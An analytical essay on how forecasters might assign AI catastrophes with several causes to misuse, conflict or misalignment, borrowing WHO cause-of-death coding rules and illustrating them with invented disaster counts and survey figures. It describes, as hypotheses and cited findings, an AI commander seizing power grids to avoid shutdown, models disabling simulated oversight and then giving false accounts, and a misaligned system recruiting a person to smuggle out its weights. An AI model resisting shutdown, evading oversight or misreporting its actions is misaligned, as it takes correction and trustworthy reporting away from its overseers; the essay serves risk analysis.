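# Attributing an AI catastrophe with several causes to a single risk route

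## Risk routes, and disasters with more than one cause

An AI catastrophe is a very large disaster that artificial intelligence helps to cause. People who estimate the chance of one often split the estimate by risk route, meaning the kind of causal path that leads to the disaster. Three common routes are misuse of an AI system by people, conflict or competition in which states or groups use AI, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody meant it to have. A single disaster can involve two or three of these routes, so forecasters have to decide where to count it. Mortality statisticians face the same problem, since many people die of several conditions together. Their rule is to pick one underlying cause for each death and record the others as contributing. AI forecasting has no agreed rule of this kind, so two forecasters can agree on every fact about every possible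 disaster and still publish different probabilities for the three routes.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Sources set very different thresholds for catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, counts a disaster as a catastrophe if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, but leaves eventual recovery possible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, uses a much lower threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a civilisational scale. The threshold has a large effect on the estimated probability. The surveyed experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030, whereas forecasting tournaments that asked about something nearer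 800 million deaths produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but a probability for any route means little unless its threshold is known.

Some catastrophes are also existential, meaning that humanity never recovers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of humanity's influence over its own future. It separates the probability of a catastrophe, *p*, from the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints after one, *Q*. Catastrophes then contribute *p* × (1 − *Q*) to existential risk, which is 1% if *p* is 10% and *Q* is 90%. A further term covers futures in which people lose influence gradually, without any single disaster. Those futures also raise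 questions of attribution, but they include no distinct event to count.

### The three routes

**Misuse** means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, adds the condition that the user must be acting against the developer's intent. Grey and Segerie drop that condition and include harm by corporations and nation states, even when the system functions exactly as designed. For example, an army that builds its own AI system and orders it to massacre civilians may not be acting against the developer's intent, since the army is the developer. The broader definition, which is used here, counts the massacre as misuse.

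**Conflict** means war or hostile rivalry between states or groups that AI makes more likely or worse. It has no fixed place in the literature. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys frameworks that divide AI catastrophe into two, three or four pathways. Shah and colleagues would put much of conflict under "structural risks", harms that arise from the interaction of many parties and that a change in one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented. Grey and Segerie treat racing between rivals as an amplifier of every other risk. Treating conflict as a separate route is therefore a choice, though a natural one for estimating how much danger peace would remove.

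**Misalignment** means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

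Bengio and colleagues also allow for misalignment with the intentions of particular communities or of society as a whole. On that reading, a system that obeys an order to kill civilians would be both misaligned and misused, and the two routes would start to overlap. They stay separate under the narrower definition, where obeying a harmful order is misuse and misalignment is a departure from what the system's developers and users wanted.

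### Why forecasters and policymakers want a figure for each route

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. The estimate, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), covers both trouble with the model itself and trouble with people, organisations and nation states. A government that accepts this combined figure still does not know whether to spend more on alignment research, on keeping dangerous models away from criminals, or on arms control.

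Governments commissioned the report by Bengio and colleagues so that institutions could act on AI risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which requires estimating how likely each risk is. Saeri and colleagues make the same case using the international risk-management standard ISO 31000, which advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then assigning effort according to that ranking.

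The remedies also differ by route. Shah and colleagues propose countering misuse by restricting access, securing the model against theft and monitoring users. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training, backed by security measures that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. Addressing conflict requires norms and institutions that no single developer can supply. Reducing one risk can leave the others unchanged. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that solving alignment and applying the solution in every leading system would eliminate only one of several credible catastrophic risks.

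A remedy for one risk route may sometimes worsen another. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user. Anyone assessing such a technique needs separate estimates of the danger it reduces and the danger it adds.

Treating risk routes separately also helps with estimation. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists several classes of AI catastrophe, including military escalation, and notes that each has its own causal pathway and may have its own distribution of losses. A forecaster who must consider a stolen pathogen design and a failed ceasefire together will probably reason poorly about both.

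The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives an example of route-level figures. Three of its 24 risks come closest to misuse, conflict and misalignment, although one of them, "competitive dynamics", covers racing between companies as well as between states.

| Risk in the survey | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, existing practices | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
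| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

These are averages of expert belief with wide margins; the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. They suggest that pragmatic measures help with all three risks and that weapons and cyberattacks remain the largest worry, though overlap between the risks makes these conclusions less secure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of their risks. They add that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. An expert who pictured a war in which an AI commander ran out of control could reasonably have counted it under any or all of the three risks.

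### A disaster with three causes

In one such war, the generals of a losing state fear that the enemy's AI-assisted command will outpace their own. They put an AI system in charge of drones, missiles and logistics months before the engineers have finished testing it. An officer then orders the system to attack the civilians of an enemy city, and it does. The killing alarms the high command, which decides to switch the system off. But the system has learned to put staying switched on above everything else, which nobody intended. To avoid the shutdown, it goes far beyond the officer's order and seizes power grids and communications networks across several continents. Water, hospitals and food distribution fail, and the number of victims passes a tenth of humanity.

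Conflict, misuse and misalignment jointly caused this catastrophe, and each was necessary. Without the war, the generals would have left the system in testing. Without the officer's order, there would have been no massacre, so no attempt to shut the system down and no seizure of infrastructure. If the system had shared its makers' goals, the massacre would still have been an atrocity, but the high command would have switched the system off and ended the disaster. Conflict came first in time and misalignment last. A prosecutor would focus on the officer, an engineer on the resistance to shutdown, and a diplomat on the war, each with good reason.

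The story is invented, but some of its links have present-day counterparts. In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool of that kind. In September, critics at a Washington hearing warned that such targeting may move too fast for human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both reports are relevant to the pressure to hand decisions to fast systems. As laboratory evidence for the last link, Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Such a strong instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, and a simulation is very different from a battlefield.

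Researchers who sort AI risks into routes generally expect the routes to mix. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Bengio and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which people deliberately build or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think less control would be good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems among the ways to lose control of AI.

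Conflict scenarios can also involve other risk routes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones. Both sides then mobilise AI-directed systems, skirmishes multiply, and humans lose control. The catalogue files the scenario under conflict and puts its cost at about $5.5 trillion, though loss of control is just as much a part of it. Whether it also involves misalignment depends on why the system erred. Shah and colleagues class a genuine misreading as a mistake, a category separate from misalignment.

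Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and describes catastrophes in which no single cause dominates. Many smaller harms from AI accumulate and weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse. On this account, such disasters normally have several causes.

It is much harder to say how common mixtures would be. Grey and Segerie expect most real AI risks to combine several causes, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which fit no single category. But that analysis covers descriptions of risks, most of them far short of catastrophe, so it cannot show what share of actual catastrophes would be mixed. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to combine their pathways into one number because that would require an explicit treatment of overlap, which they do not attempt.

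### One hundred imagined disasters

An invented example with 1,000 equally likely futures shows how the routes overlap. No AI catastrophe happens in 900 of them, and one happens in each of the other 100, so the total probability of catastrophe is 10% and each disaster adds 0.1 percentage points to that total. For each group of disasters, the table lists the routes involved, which cause came first, which came last, and which were necessary.

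| Routes involved | Disasters | First cause | Last cause | What the disaster required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 10 | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| Conflict only | 10 | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| Misalignment only | 30 | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Misuse and conflict | 10 | Conflict | Misuse | Both |
| Misuse and misalignment | 15 | Misuse | Misalignment | Either one was enough |
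| Conflict and misalignment | 15 | Conflict | Misalignment | Both |
| All three | 10 | Conflict | Misalignment | All three |
| **Total** | **100** | | | |

Of the 100 disasters, 50 have a single route, so their attribution is clear. Misuse accounts for 10 of these, conflict for 10 and misalignment for 30. The other 50 are harder to attribute because each has more than one route.

Among these, the ten disasters that combine all three routes follow the pattern of the war story. In the ten that combine misuse and conflict, a war might drive a commander to release an AI-designed pathogen that the commander would never have used in peacetime, while the AI system does only what it is told. In the 15 that combine conflict and misalignment, rival states hastily hand their forces over to AI systems, and one of those systems, without a criminal order from anyone, escalates the fighting in pursuit of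 a goal its makers never intended.

The 15 disasters that combine misuse and misalignment have a different structure. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to spread a disease that would by itself kill a tenth of humanity. Before the epidemic peaks, an unrelated AI system with unintended goals cuts off so much power and water that as many people would have died without any epidemic. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two or more causes were each enough to produce the outcome. The catastrophe would still have happened if either the terrorists or the misaligned system had been absent, but not if both had been.

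These facts are all stipulated, and the numbers are not estimates. The even split between single and mixed disasters keeps the arithmetic easy. Real investigators would have to work out which cause came first and which ones were necessary, often from poor records, and they might well disagree. This example assumes they know these things perfectly, so any disagreement about a route's probability must come from the attribution rule, which determines the route or routes a disaster counts under. Some rules use only the first column of causes or only the last, while others depend on what the disaster required, so they classify the same 100 disasters differently.

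## Assigning a disaster to the cause that started it, as death certificates do

One way to classify a disaster with several causes is to count it only under the cause that set off the others. Death statistics follow an official version of this rule. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a coded list of diseases and injuries with instructions for using it. According to *Cause of death*, WHO's online introduction to the system, the rule dates to 1948, when the Sixth Decennial International Revision Conference agreed that the main tables should show each death under its underlying cause.

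WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) defines the underlying cause as "the disease or injury which initiated the train of morbid events" that ended in death or, after an accident or act of violence, as the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. In one of the guide's examples, a person loses a leg under a bus and bleeds to death. The bleeding is the direct cause of death, and the collision with the bus is the underlying cause.

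### The two parts of the certificate

Doctors record causes of death on a standard form, which WHO last revised in 2016, after more than 50 years. Part 1 has four lines, (a) to (d), linked by the words "due to". The doctor writes the condition that led directly to death on line (a), its cause on line (b), and so on back to the start of the chain. If the doctor fills in the form correctly, the lowest line used holds the starting point. Part 2 lists other significant conditions that contributed to the death but lie outside the chain. The doctor also notes how long before death each condition began. The form also has boxes for the manner of death, with options such as disease, accident, assault and war, and for any recent pregnancy.

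*Certification of causes of death in Europe* (Baska, Borges-Ferro et al., 2023), a manual for doctors, gives the example of a 63-year-old man with a 15-year history of peptic ulcer. The ulcer perforated, the lining of his abdomen became inflamed, and he died. On the death certificate, his doctor writes acute peritonitis (the inflammation) on line (a), the perforated ulcer on line (b) and peptic ulcer disease on line (c).

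Another of their patients, a 66-year-old woman, died of heart failure due to atherosclerotic heart disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries. She had depended on nicotine for 30 years, which the doctor enters in Part 2. Her death counts under heart disease, so the main table doesn't show that she smoked, although statistics that use every entry on the certificate would.

### How a coder selects the underlying cause

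A trained coder, or software such as DORIS, which WHO provides free to countries, gives every entry on the doctor's certificate an ICD code and then selects one as the underlying cause. The procedure has twelve steps in a fixed order. Steps SP1 to SP8 find the starting point of the chain, and M1 to M4 check whether special rules modify it.

| Step | What the coder does |
|---|---|
| SP1 | If the certificate lists only one condition, selects it |
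| SP2 | If the doctor used only one line of Part 1, selects the first condition on that line |
| SP3 | If the doctor used several lines, selects the first condition on the lowest one, provided it could have caused everything above it |
| SP4 | Failing that, follows the first chain that ends in the direct cause of death and selects its start |
| SP5 | If there is no such chain, selects the direct cause of death itself |
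| SP6 | Switches to another condition on the certificate if it obviously caused the one selected so far |
| SP7 | Sets aside vague conditions, such as respiratory failure, and starts again |
| SP8 | Sets aside conditions unlikely to kill, such as hearing loss, unless they led to something serious |
| M1 | Applies special instructions that replace particular causes or combine them with others |
| M2 | Replaces a general term with a more specific one from the same certificate |
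| M3 | Returns to SP6 if M1 or M2 has changed the selection |
| M4 | Applies further rules on surgery, injuries, poisoning and maternal deaths |

An example certificate from WHO shows why the later steps matter. On line (a), the doctor wrote sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Line (b) lists "arterial disease" and "arterial embolism of left leg" (a clot blocking an artery). The doctor left lines (c) and (d) blank and put colon cancer in Part 2.

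SP1 and SP2 do not apply, since the certificate lists several conditions on more than one line. At SP3 the coder selects arterial disease, the first condition on the lowest line in use, because it could have caused the sepsis. SP6 to SP8 and M1 do not change that selection. At M2 the coder replaces it with the embolism, which is a more specific kind of arterial disease. Because the selection has changed, the coder returns to SP6 under M3, looks for an obvious cause of the embolism, and selects colon cancer. M4 does not change this, so the underlying cause of death is colon cancer, although the doctor had placed it outside the chain.

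If the doctor had also written atherosclerosis on line (c), the coder would start from that, exchange it for arterial disease under a special instruction at M1, and arrive at the embolism at M2. The coder would not return to SP6 this time, because the certificate already gives an acceptable cause for the embolism. The extra line, which might well be accurate, would move the death from the cancer figures to arterial embolism of the left leg.

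### The case for counting the first cause

The rule's main advantage is that it counts each death once. A country that registers 500,000 deaths can publish a table of causes that adds up to 500,000, however many conditions each person had. Officials can then state a disease's share of all deaths without subtracting overlaps or adding long qualifications.

Countries can also compare their tables. If one country counted a death with both heart disease and cancer under cancer and its neighbour counted such a death under heart disease, a difference between their cancer rates might reflect only their coding. WHO tells national offices to report apparent errors in the instructions and keep applying the rule, rather than correct it themselves, because a correction in one country would make its data less useful for comparison.

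The rule also spares coders the difficult judgement of whether the person would otherwise have lived. Suppose a woman trips on a carpet, breaks her hip and dies of pneumonia. To say that the fall started the chain, a coder needs to know roughly what happened, which is much easier to work out from a certificate than how she would have fared without the fall.

WHO says it defines the underlying cause this way to aid prevention. Public health measures save lives by breaking the chain of events that leads to harm, and the underlying cause is where that chain began. Breaking any link would prevent the final harm, but an early break is better if it is cheap and prevents other harm along the way. Successfully treating the man's ulcer, for example, would have spared him the pain and the perforation as well as the peritonitis.

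AI disasters may not fit that pattern as well. If a war starts the chain of events, preventing the war would save many lives besides those lost in the AI disaster. But states have tried to prevent wars for centuries, with mixed success, and engineers might find it easier to build a dependable way of shutting an AI system down. Counting the disaster under conflict in a forecast correctly records how it started, but it doesn't follow that preventing war should be funded first.

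### What the coding conventions decide

Coders choose the first cause using lists of which conditions can cause which. Both medicine and public health policy shape those lists. WHO says its aim is the most useful statistics possible, and that its instructions apply "whether they might be considered medically correct or not". For example, coders may not accept suicide as due to anything else, so a suicide after years of severe depression counts as suicide. They also may not accept a car crash as due to a heart attack at the wheel.

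The coding of tuberculosis and COVID-19 deaths shows how much such conventions matter. Coders accept HIV, the virus that weakens the immune system, as a cause of tuberculosis but not of COVID-19. The ICD's HIV codes include a category for "HIV disease associated with tuberculosis", so when a doctor certifies that someone died of tuberculosis due to HIV, the death counts under HIV.

This convention affects a large number of deaths. WHO's 2026 global tuberculosis report estimates that 1.13 million people died of the disease in 2025, including 137,000 people with HIV, according to EconoTimes' *India Meets WHO TB Death-Reduction Goal Five Years Late* (2026). If the death certificates of all 137,000 named HIV as the cause of the tuberculosis, coders would assign those deaths to HIV, leaving about 993,000 under tuberculosis, 12% fewer.

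Changes in the disease itself rarely move the total as much in a year as the coding convention does. Tuberculosis deaths fell by about 50,000 between 2024 and 2025, from the 1.18 million that Smith (2026), in *WHO report*, gives for 2024. The convention covers nearly three times as many people. Its effect is also larger than a recent revision of the estimates. In March, WHO's fact sheet *Tuberculosis* (2026) put the toll for 2024 at 1.23 million, including 150,000 people with HIV, and by November WHO had lowered the total by 50,000.

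The same fact sheet describes tuberculosis as the leading killer of people with HIV. Both ways of counting these deaths are reasonable. Tuberculosis programmes want to know how many people the disease kills, and HIV programmes want to know how many people die because HIV has weakened their immunity. But adding WHO's tuberculosis total to an HIV total that follows the ICD convention counts many people twice.

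WHO made an exception for COVID-19 in June 2020. Under its special instructions, *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19* (2020), coders never treat COVID-19 as due to another condition. WHO's stated reason was the intense need for data. In one model certificate, a patient who had lived with HIV for five years caught COVID-19 and died about a week later of acute respiratory distress. The doctor writes COVID-19 on the lowest line of Part 1 and HIV in Part 2, and the death counts under COVID-19. WHO's examples of errors include a certificate that gives HIV as the cause of the COVID-19.

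When a person with HIV dies of tuberculosis, it counts as an HIV death. If that person dies of COVID-19 instead, it counts as a COVID-19 death, even though weakened immunity might have played the same part in either case.

The COVID-19 convention has limits. If a patient with COVID-19 dies of injuries from a car accident, the accident is the underlying cause, and the doctor may mention COVID-19 in Part 2 if it made the consequences worse. When COVID-19 kills a pregnant woman, coders use a maternal category and add a second code to record the infection. Otherwise the convention has lasted. WHO's ICD-11 guide puts COVID-19 on a standing list of diseases that coders never accept as due to anything else, even HIV. The list also includes cholera, plague, influenza and Ebola.

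During a pandemic, a health ministry has good reason to count all these deaths in a single row of the table. The figure in that row then depends on what the ministry needs to monitor as well as on what started each chain of events.

### A catastrophe certificate

The death certificate form adapts easily to AI catastrophes. Part 1 would trace the chain of causes back from the mass deaths, and Part 2 would list conditions that made the disaster more likely or worse but were not part of that chain. An extra column would give each entry's risk route, if it has one.

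Here is the certificate for the war story. The intervals are invented because the story has no dates, and the state of the power grids in Part 2 is also invented.

| Line | Entry | Route | Time before deaths passed a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a) Direct cause of the deaths | Water, hospitals and food distribution fail on several continents | None | 6 weeks |
| 1(b) due to | AI system seizes power grids and communications networks to prevent its own shutdown | Misalignment | 7 weeks |
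| 1(c) due to | Officer orders the system to attack civilians, and the high command then decides to switch it off | Misuse | 8 weeks |
| 1(d) due to | Generals who are losing a war put the untested system in command | Conflict | 5 months |
| 2 Other contributing conditions | Many power grids lack protection against remote takeover | None | Several years |

A coder who followed the medical steps would reach SP3 and find that the war could have caused everything above it, since the early handover led to the officer's order and the order led to the attempted shutdown. Nothing else on the certificate obviously caused the war, so SP6 doesn't change the result. The coder would therefore attribute the disaster to conflict. Misuse and misalignment would remain on the certificate as contributing causes, as would the unprotected power grids, which don't belong to any risk route.

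The wording of line 1(b) can change which risk the disaster counts under. WHO forbids coders to accept a condition as due to something that began later. The certificate records the seizure of the grids, which came after the war had started. Suppose the forecaster had instead written "AI system with an unintended goal". The system may have acquired that goal in training, before the war. If so, the war could not have caused it, and a coder would have to reject that link and count the disaster under misalignment. Medical certificates date a disease from its onset, even if doctors diagnose it much later, which is an argument for dating misalignment from training. The certificate here uses the date of the first harmful act instead, a choice that keeps it consistent with the order of causes in the 100 disasters.

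### The first-cause rule and the 100 disasters

If forecasters count each of the 100 disasters under its first cause, the single-route disasters stay under the same routes, and the other 50 split as follows.

| Routes involved | Disasters | Chain, from first cause to last | Counted under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and conflict | 10 | Conflict, then misuse | Conflict |
| Misuse and misalignment | 15 | Misuse, then an unrelated misaligned system | Misuse |
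| Conflict and misalignment | 15 | Conflict, then misalignment | Conflict |
| All three | 10 | Conflict, then misuse, then misalignment | Conflict |

Adding the disasters that had a single route (10 misuse, 10 conflict and 30 misalignment) gives 25 misuse, 45 conflict and 30 misalignment disasters. Each of the 100 disasters is counted once. The route-level probabilities are therefore 2.5%, 4.5% and 3.0%, which add up to 10%.

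Conflict comes out as the largest route because it starts 35 of the 50 mixed disasters. Misalignment gets none of the 50 because it starts none of them. The 3.0% covers only the disasters that misalignment starts. It is far lower than the chance that a misaligned system would help to cause a catastrophe, because misalignment plays a part in 70 of the 100 disasters.

In the 15 disasters that combine misuse and misalignment, the terrorists' epidemic and the misaligned system's power cuts are independent, so the words "due to" cannot connect them, and the coder would choose whichever cause the forecaster wrote first. If the forecaster wrote the epidemic on line (a) and the power cuts on line (b), the coder would find at SP3 that the power cuts did not cause the epidemic, find no chain at SP4, and fall back at SP5 on line (a). If the forecaster put both on one line, the coder would take the first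 of them at SP2.

Death certificates have the same weakness, because the order in which a doctor lists conditions can change the assigned cause. In one of WHO's examples, a patient has died of pneumonia. Line (b) lists heart failure and a hip fracture, and line (c) lists coronary atherosclerosis and tripping on a carpet. If the doctor writes heart failure before the hip fracture, the coder traces the death to atherosclerosis, a disease, but if the hip fracture comes first, the coder traces it to the trip, an accident.

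The figure of 25 for misuse therefore also depends on the convention that a forecaster with two independent causes writes down the earlier one first. If the later cause came first, the 15 disasters would move to misalignment. Conventions like those for suicide and COVID-19 would reassign other groups of disasters.

| Convention | Misuse / conflict / misalignment |
|---|---|
| Count each disaster under its earliest cause | 25 / 45 / 30 |
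| As above, but write the misaligned system first in the 15 disasters where either cause was enough | 10 / 45 / 45 |
| Never accept a deliberate act of harm as due to another route, as with suicide | 45 / 25 / 30 |
| Never accept misalignment as due to another route, as with COVID-19 | 25 / 20 / 55 |

Each convention has some merit. Courts and ordinary morality often treat a deliberate crime as the start of a new chain of events, even if a war made it likelier, which favours the suicide-style convention. That convention moves 20 disasters from conflict to misuse. The COVID-19-style convention would suit an agency whose job is to watch for a new and poorly understood danger, and it moves 25 disasters from conflict to misalignment. Every row adds up to 100 because it counts each disaster exactly once, so the total doesn't help in choosing between the conventions. The choice does change which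 route is largest, from conflict in the first row to misalignment in the last.

### What the medical procedure has and AI forecasting lacks

The most important thing missing from AI attribution is an equivalent of WHO's lists of accepted and rejected sequences, which let a coder catch a death certificate with its entries in the wrong order. If a doctor writes that pneumonia caused liver metastases, the coder will treat this as a mistake and look elsewhere for the starting cause. With three AI risk routes, there are six possible links from one route to another, and it is hard to rule out any of them.

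| Link | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Conflict causes misuse | A war drives a commander to release a pathogen |
| Conflict causes misalignment | Rival states deploy systems before testing has exposed their unintended goals |
| Misuse causes conflict | Terrorists carry out an AI-assisted attack that one state blames on another |
| Misuse causes misalignment | Saboteurs tamper with a system's training, and it acquires goals that even they did not intend |
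| Misalignment causes misuse | A misaligned system recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, as Shah and colleagues imagine |
| Misalignment causes conflict | A misaligned system provokes a war in pursuit of its own goal |

Since all six links are plausible, a coder at SP3 would accept almost any order a forecaster wrote down. The check would find few errors, and the result would depend on the forecaster's own view of the chain. A useful list for AI would have to be more specific than the three routes. Under such a list, a race between states might be an acceptable cause of a misaligned system's release if the developers skipped a planned test, but not if they completed every test and the tests missed the problem.

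Forecasters also have no agreed list of terms too vague to serve as an underlying cause. Medicine needs such a list because doctors often fill in death certificates with conditions such as heart failure, which many diseases can cause. Baska and colleagues call these entries "garbage codes", a term from the epidemiologists Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, and report that analysts usually redistribute such deaths among better-defined causes. "Loss of control" may be the nearest equivalent in AI. It describes a late stage that a war, a saboteur or a misaligned system could each cause, so a forecast that lists it separately may count disasters there that belong under those three routes.

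The ICD's categories also cover every death without overlapping, whereas the AI routes overlap under the broader definitions of misalignment.

WHO expects a qualified doctor to complete a death certificate after examining the body, talking to relatives and consulting the medical records. Where there is no doctor, an interviewer can ask the family a standard set of questions, a method known as verbal autopsy. Forecasters deal with disasters that have not happened, so they would have to invent the chain of events before they could certify it. They could still write a certificate for each scenario and then give the scenario a probability. Two forecasters who disagreed about conflict could then see whether they expected different disasters or had only put the same events in a different order.

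Finally, someone has to keep the rules up to date. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, adopts the rules for selecting a cause of death, and anyone can propose a change through an online platform. The online edition of WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, still labelled "draft", keeps all twelve steps but adds an entry on neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells, to its instructions on obvious causes. No organisation maintains such rules for AI catastrophes, so forecasters who adopt the first-cause rule will have to write their own conventions and publish them with their figures.

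## Assigning a disaster by its last step, its main cause or a fixed order of priority

AI risk researchers have rarely classified a disaster by the cause that started it. When they have had to choose one route, they have usually gone by the last step, the most important cause, or an order of priority among routes set in advance. Each of these methods still counts a disaster once, but the resulting split can be far from the 25 / 45 / 30 that the first-cause rule gives for the 100 disasters.

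### A survey that defined war by its final act

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of five scenarios, plus a catch-all for anything else.

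The figures are six years old and mainly of historical interest. The definitions are still useful because Clarke and colleagues wrote attribution rules into them to try to keep the scenarios distinct.

| Scenario | What happens | Condition that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | None |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically | None |
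| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | Neither of the two scenarios above also occurs |
| War | A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe | Deliberate human acts are the proximate cause, and there would have been no catastrophe without AI |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI | The misuse did not happen in a war that AI developments had brought about |

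The definition of war refers to the proximate cause, the one nearest the outcome, so it includes a last-step rule. If commanders choose to fire AI-enabled or nuclear weapons and humanity dies out, the catastrophe counts as war. If their AI systems cause it by escalating the fighting against everyone's wishes, it falls outside the category, even though it happened during a war, because the last step was not a deliberate human act.

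The condition on misuse is a priority rule that ranks misuse below war. If a commander releases an AI-designed pathogen during a war, the catastrophe is classified as war if AI provoked the war, and as misuse if the war would have happened anyway. The condition on part 1 of "What failure looks like" likewise ranks it below the other two misalignment scenarios.

These definitions can be applied to the 100 disasters if we ignore that the survey covered only existential catastrophes. In 40 of the mixed disasters a misaligned system acts last, which rules out war. The ten that combine misuse and conflict count as war if AI brought those wars about, and the totals for misuse, war and misalignment are then 10 / 20 / 70. Otherwise they count as misuse, and the totals are 20 / 10 / 70. However, the definition of misuse doesn't exclude disasters that also involve a misaligned system, so a respondent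 could fairly have put the 15 disasters with a terrorist epidemic and an unrelated misaligned system under misuse. That would change 10 / 20 / 70 to 25 / 20 / 55.

The respondents rated the five scenarios about equally likely. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for other scenarios. The means were 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for the rest. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%.

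The averages were similar, but individual respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

People who worked on policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, and technical researchers about misalignment, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the fuller paper on the survey. The post gives the figures as roughly 10% against 15%, read off a graph. The gap may exist because policy specialists know more about war. Or both groups may have imagined much the same disasters, such as a war in which an AI system runs out of control, and classified them differently. The survey did not ask respondents how they classified disasters with several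 causes, so its results can't separate these explanations.

In a reply to readers on the forum LessWrong, Clarke and colleagues listed "the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios" among the limitations of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". Two years later a reader, Maxime Riche, used the figures to compare the importance of different research fields. Clarke answered that the scenarios overlap, and that better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Riche thought the misalignment scenarios overlapped fairly little with the other two. The published results don't include an estimate of the overlap, so neither could settle the point.

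### The would-be dictator who loses control

An older and simpler scheme sorts AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected that "accident" suggests an event nobody could have foreseen, while "misuse" suggests that someone malicious got the result they wanted. He expected something in between, in which people deploy AI recklessly for their own gain without wanting to destroy the world. He thought most of the risk was structural, arising from incentives and competition as well as individual choices.

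Rob Bensinger defended the distinction in the discussion below the post, basing it on whether the developers intended the harm that their AI system does. He also considered a mixed case, in which someone tries to become a dictator with the help of AI but fails to align the system. Bensinger would count this as an accident, because the person's goal doesn't matter "if you're completely unable to achieve that goal" and events would unfold much as in any other accident.

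"Accident" in this sense is close to misalignment, so Bensinger puts misalignment ahead of misuse. His reason is a good one for anyone who has to contain the system, because shutting down an AI that no longer obeys anyone is much the same task whether a tyrant or a careless company built it.

But this reason supports the rule only when the wrongdoer fails completely, and in the 100 disasters the wrongdoers get at least part of what they want. The terrorists' epidemic spreads as planned, and in the war story the AI system carries out the officer's order before it turns to the power grids. Bensinger's rule would put all 25 disasters that involve both misuse and misalignment under misalignment, although his argument doesn't clearly justify this for any of them. The argument also leaves out why the would-be dictator's system existed at all. Police might have prevented that disaster by arresting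 the plotters, without any progress on alignment.

Krueger also asked Bensinger what "intend" meant. It could mean seeking an outcome, or only knowing that one's conduct could lead to it. A company that causes a disaster by releasing a system despite clear warnings has caused an accident under the first meaning, but perhaps not under the second. Krueger insisted that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Forecasters who sort disasters by intention therefore have to say how much foresight counts as intention, or they may classify the same reckless release differently.

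Another participant, Steven Byrnes, described a disaster that he thought was neither an accident nor misuse. Generals in two countries order their AI systems to win a war, even if that means killing enemy civilians and bystanders. Both systems obey, and together they kill everyone. His reasons were that the systems were pursuing the goals they had been given and that neither side was necessarily a "bad actor". Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended the outcome.

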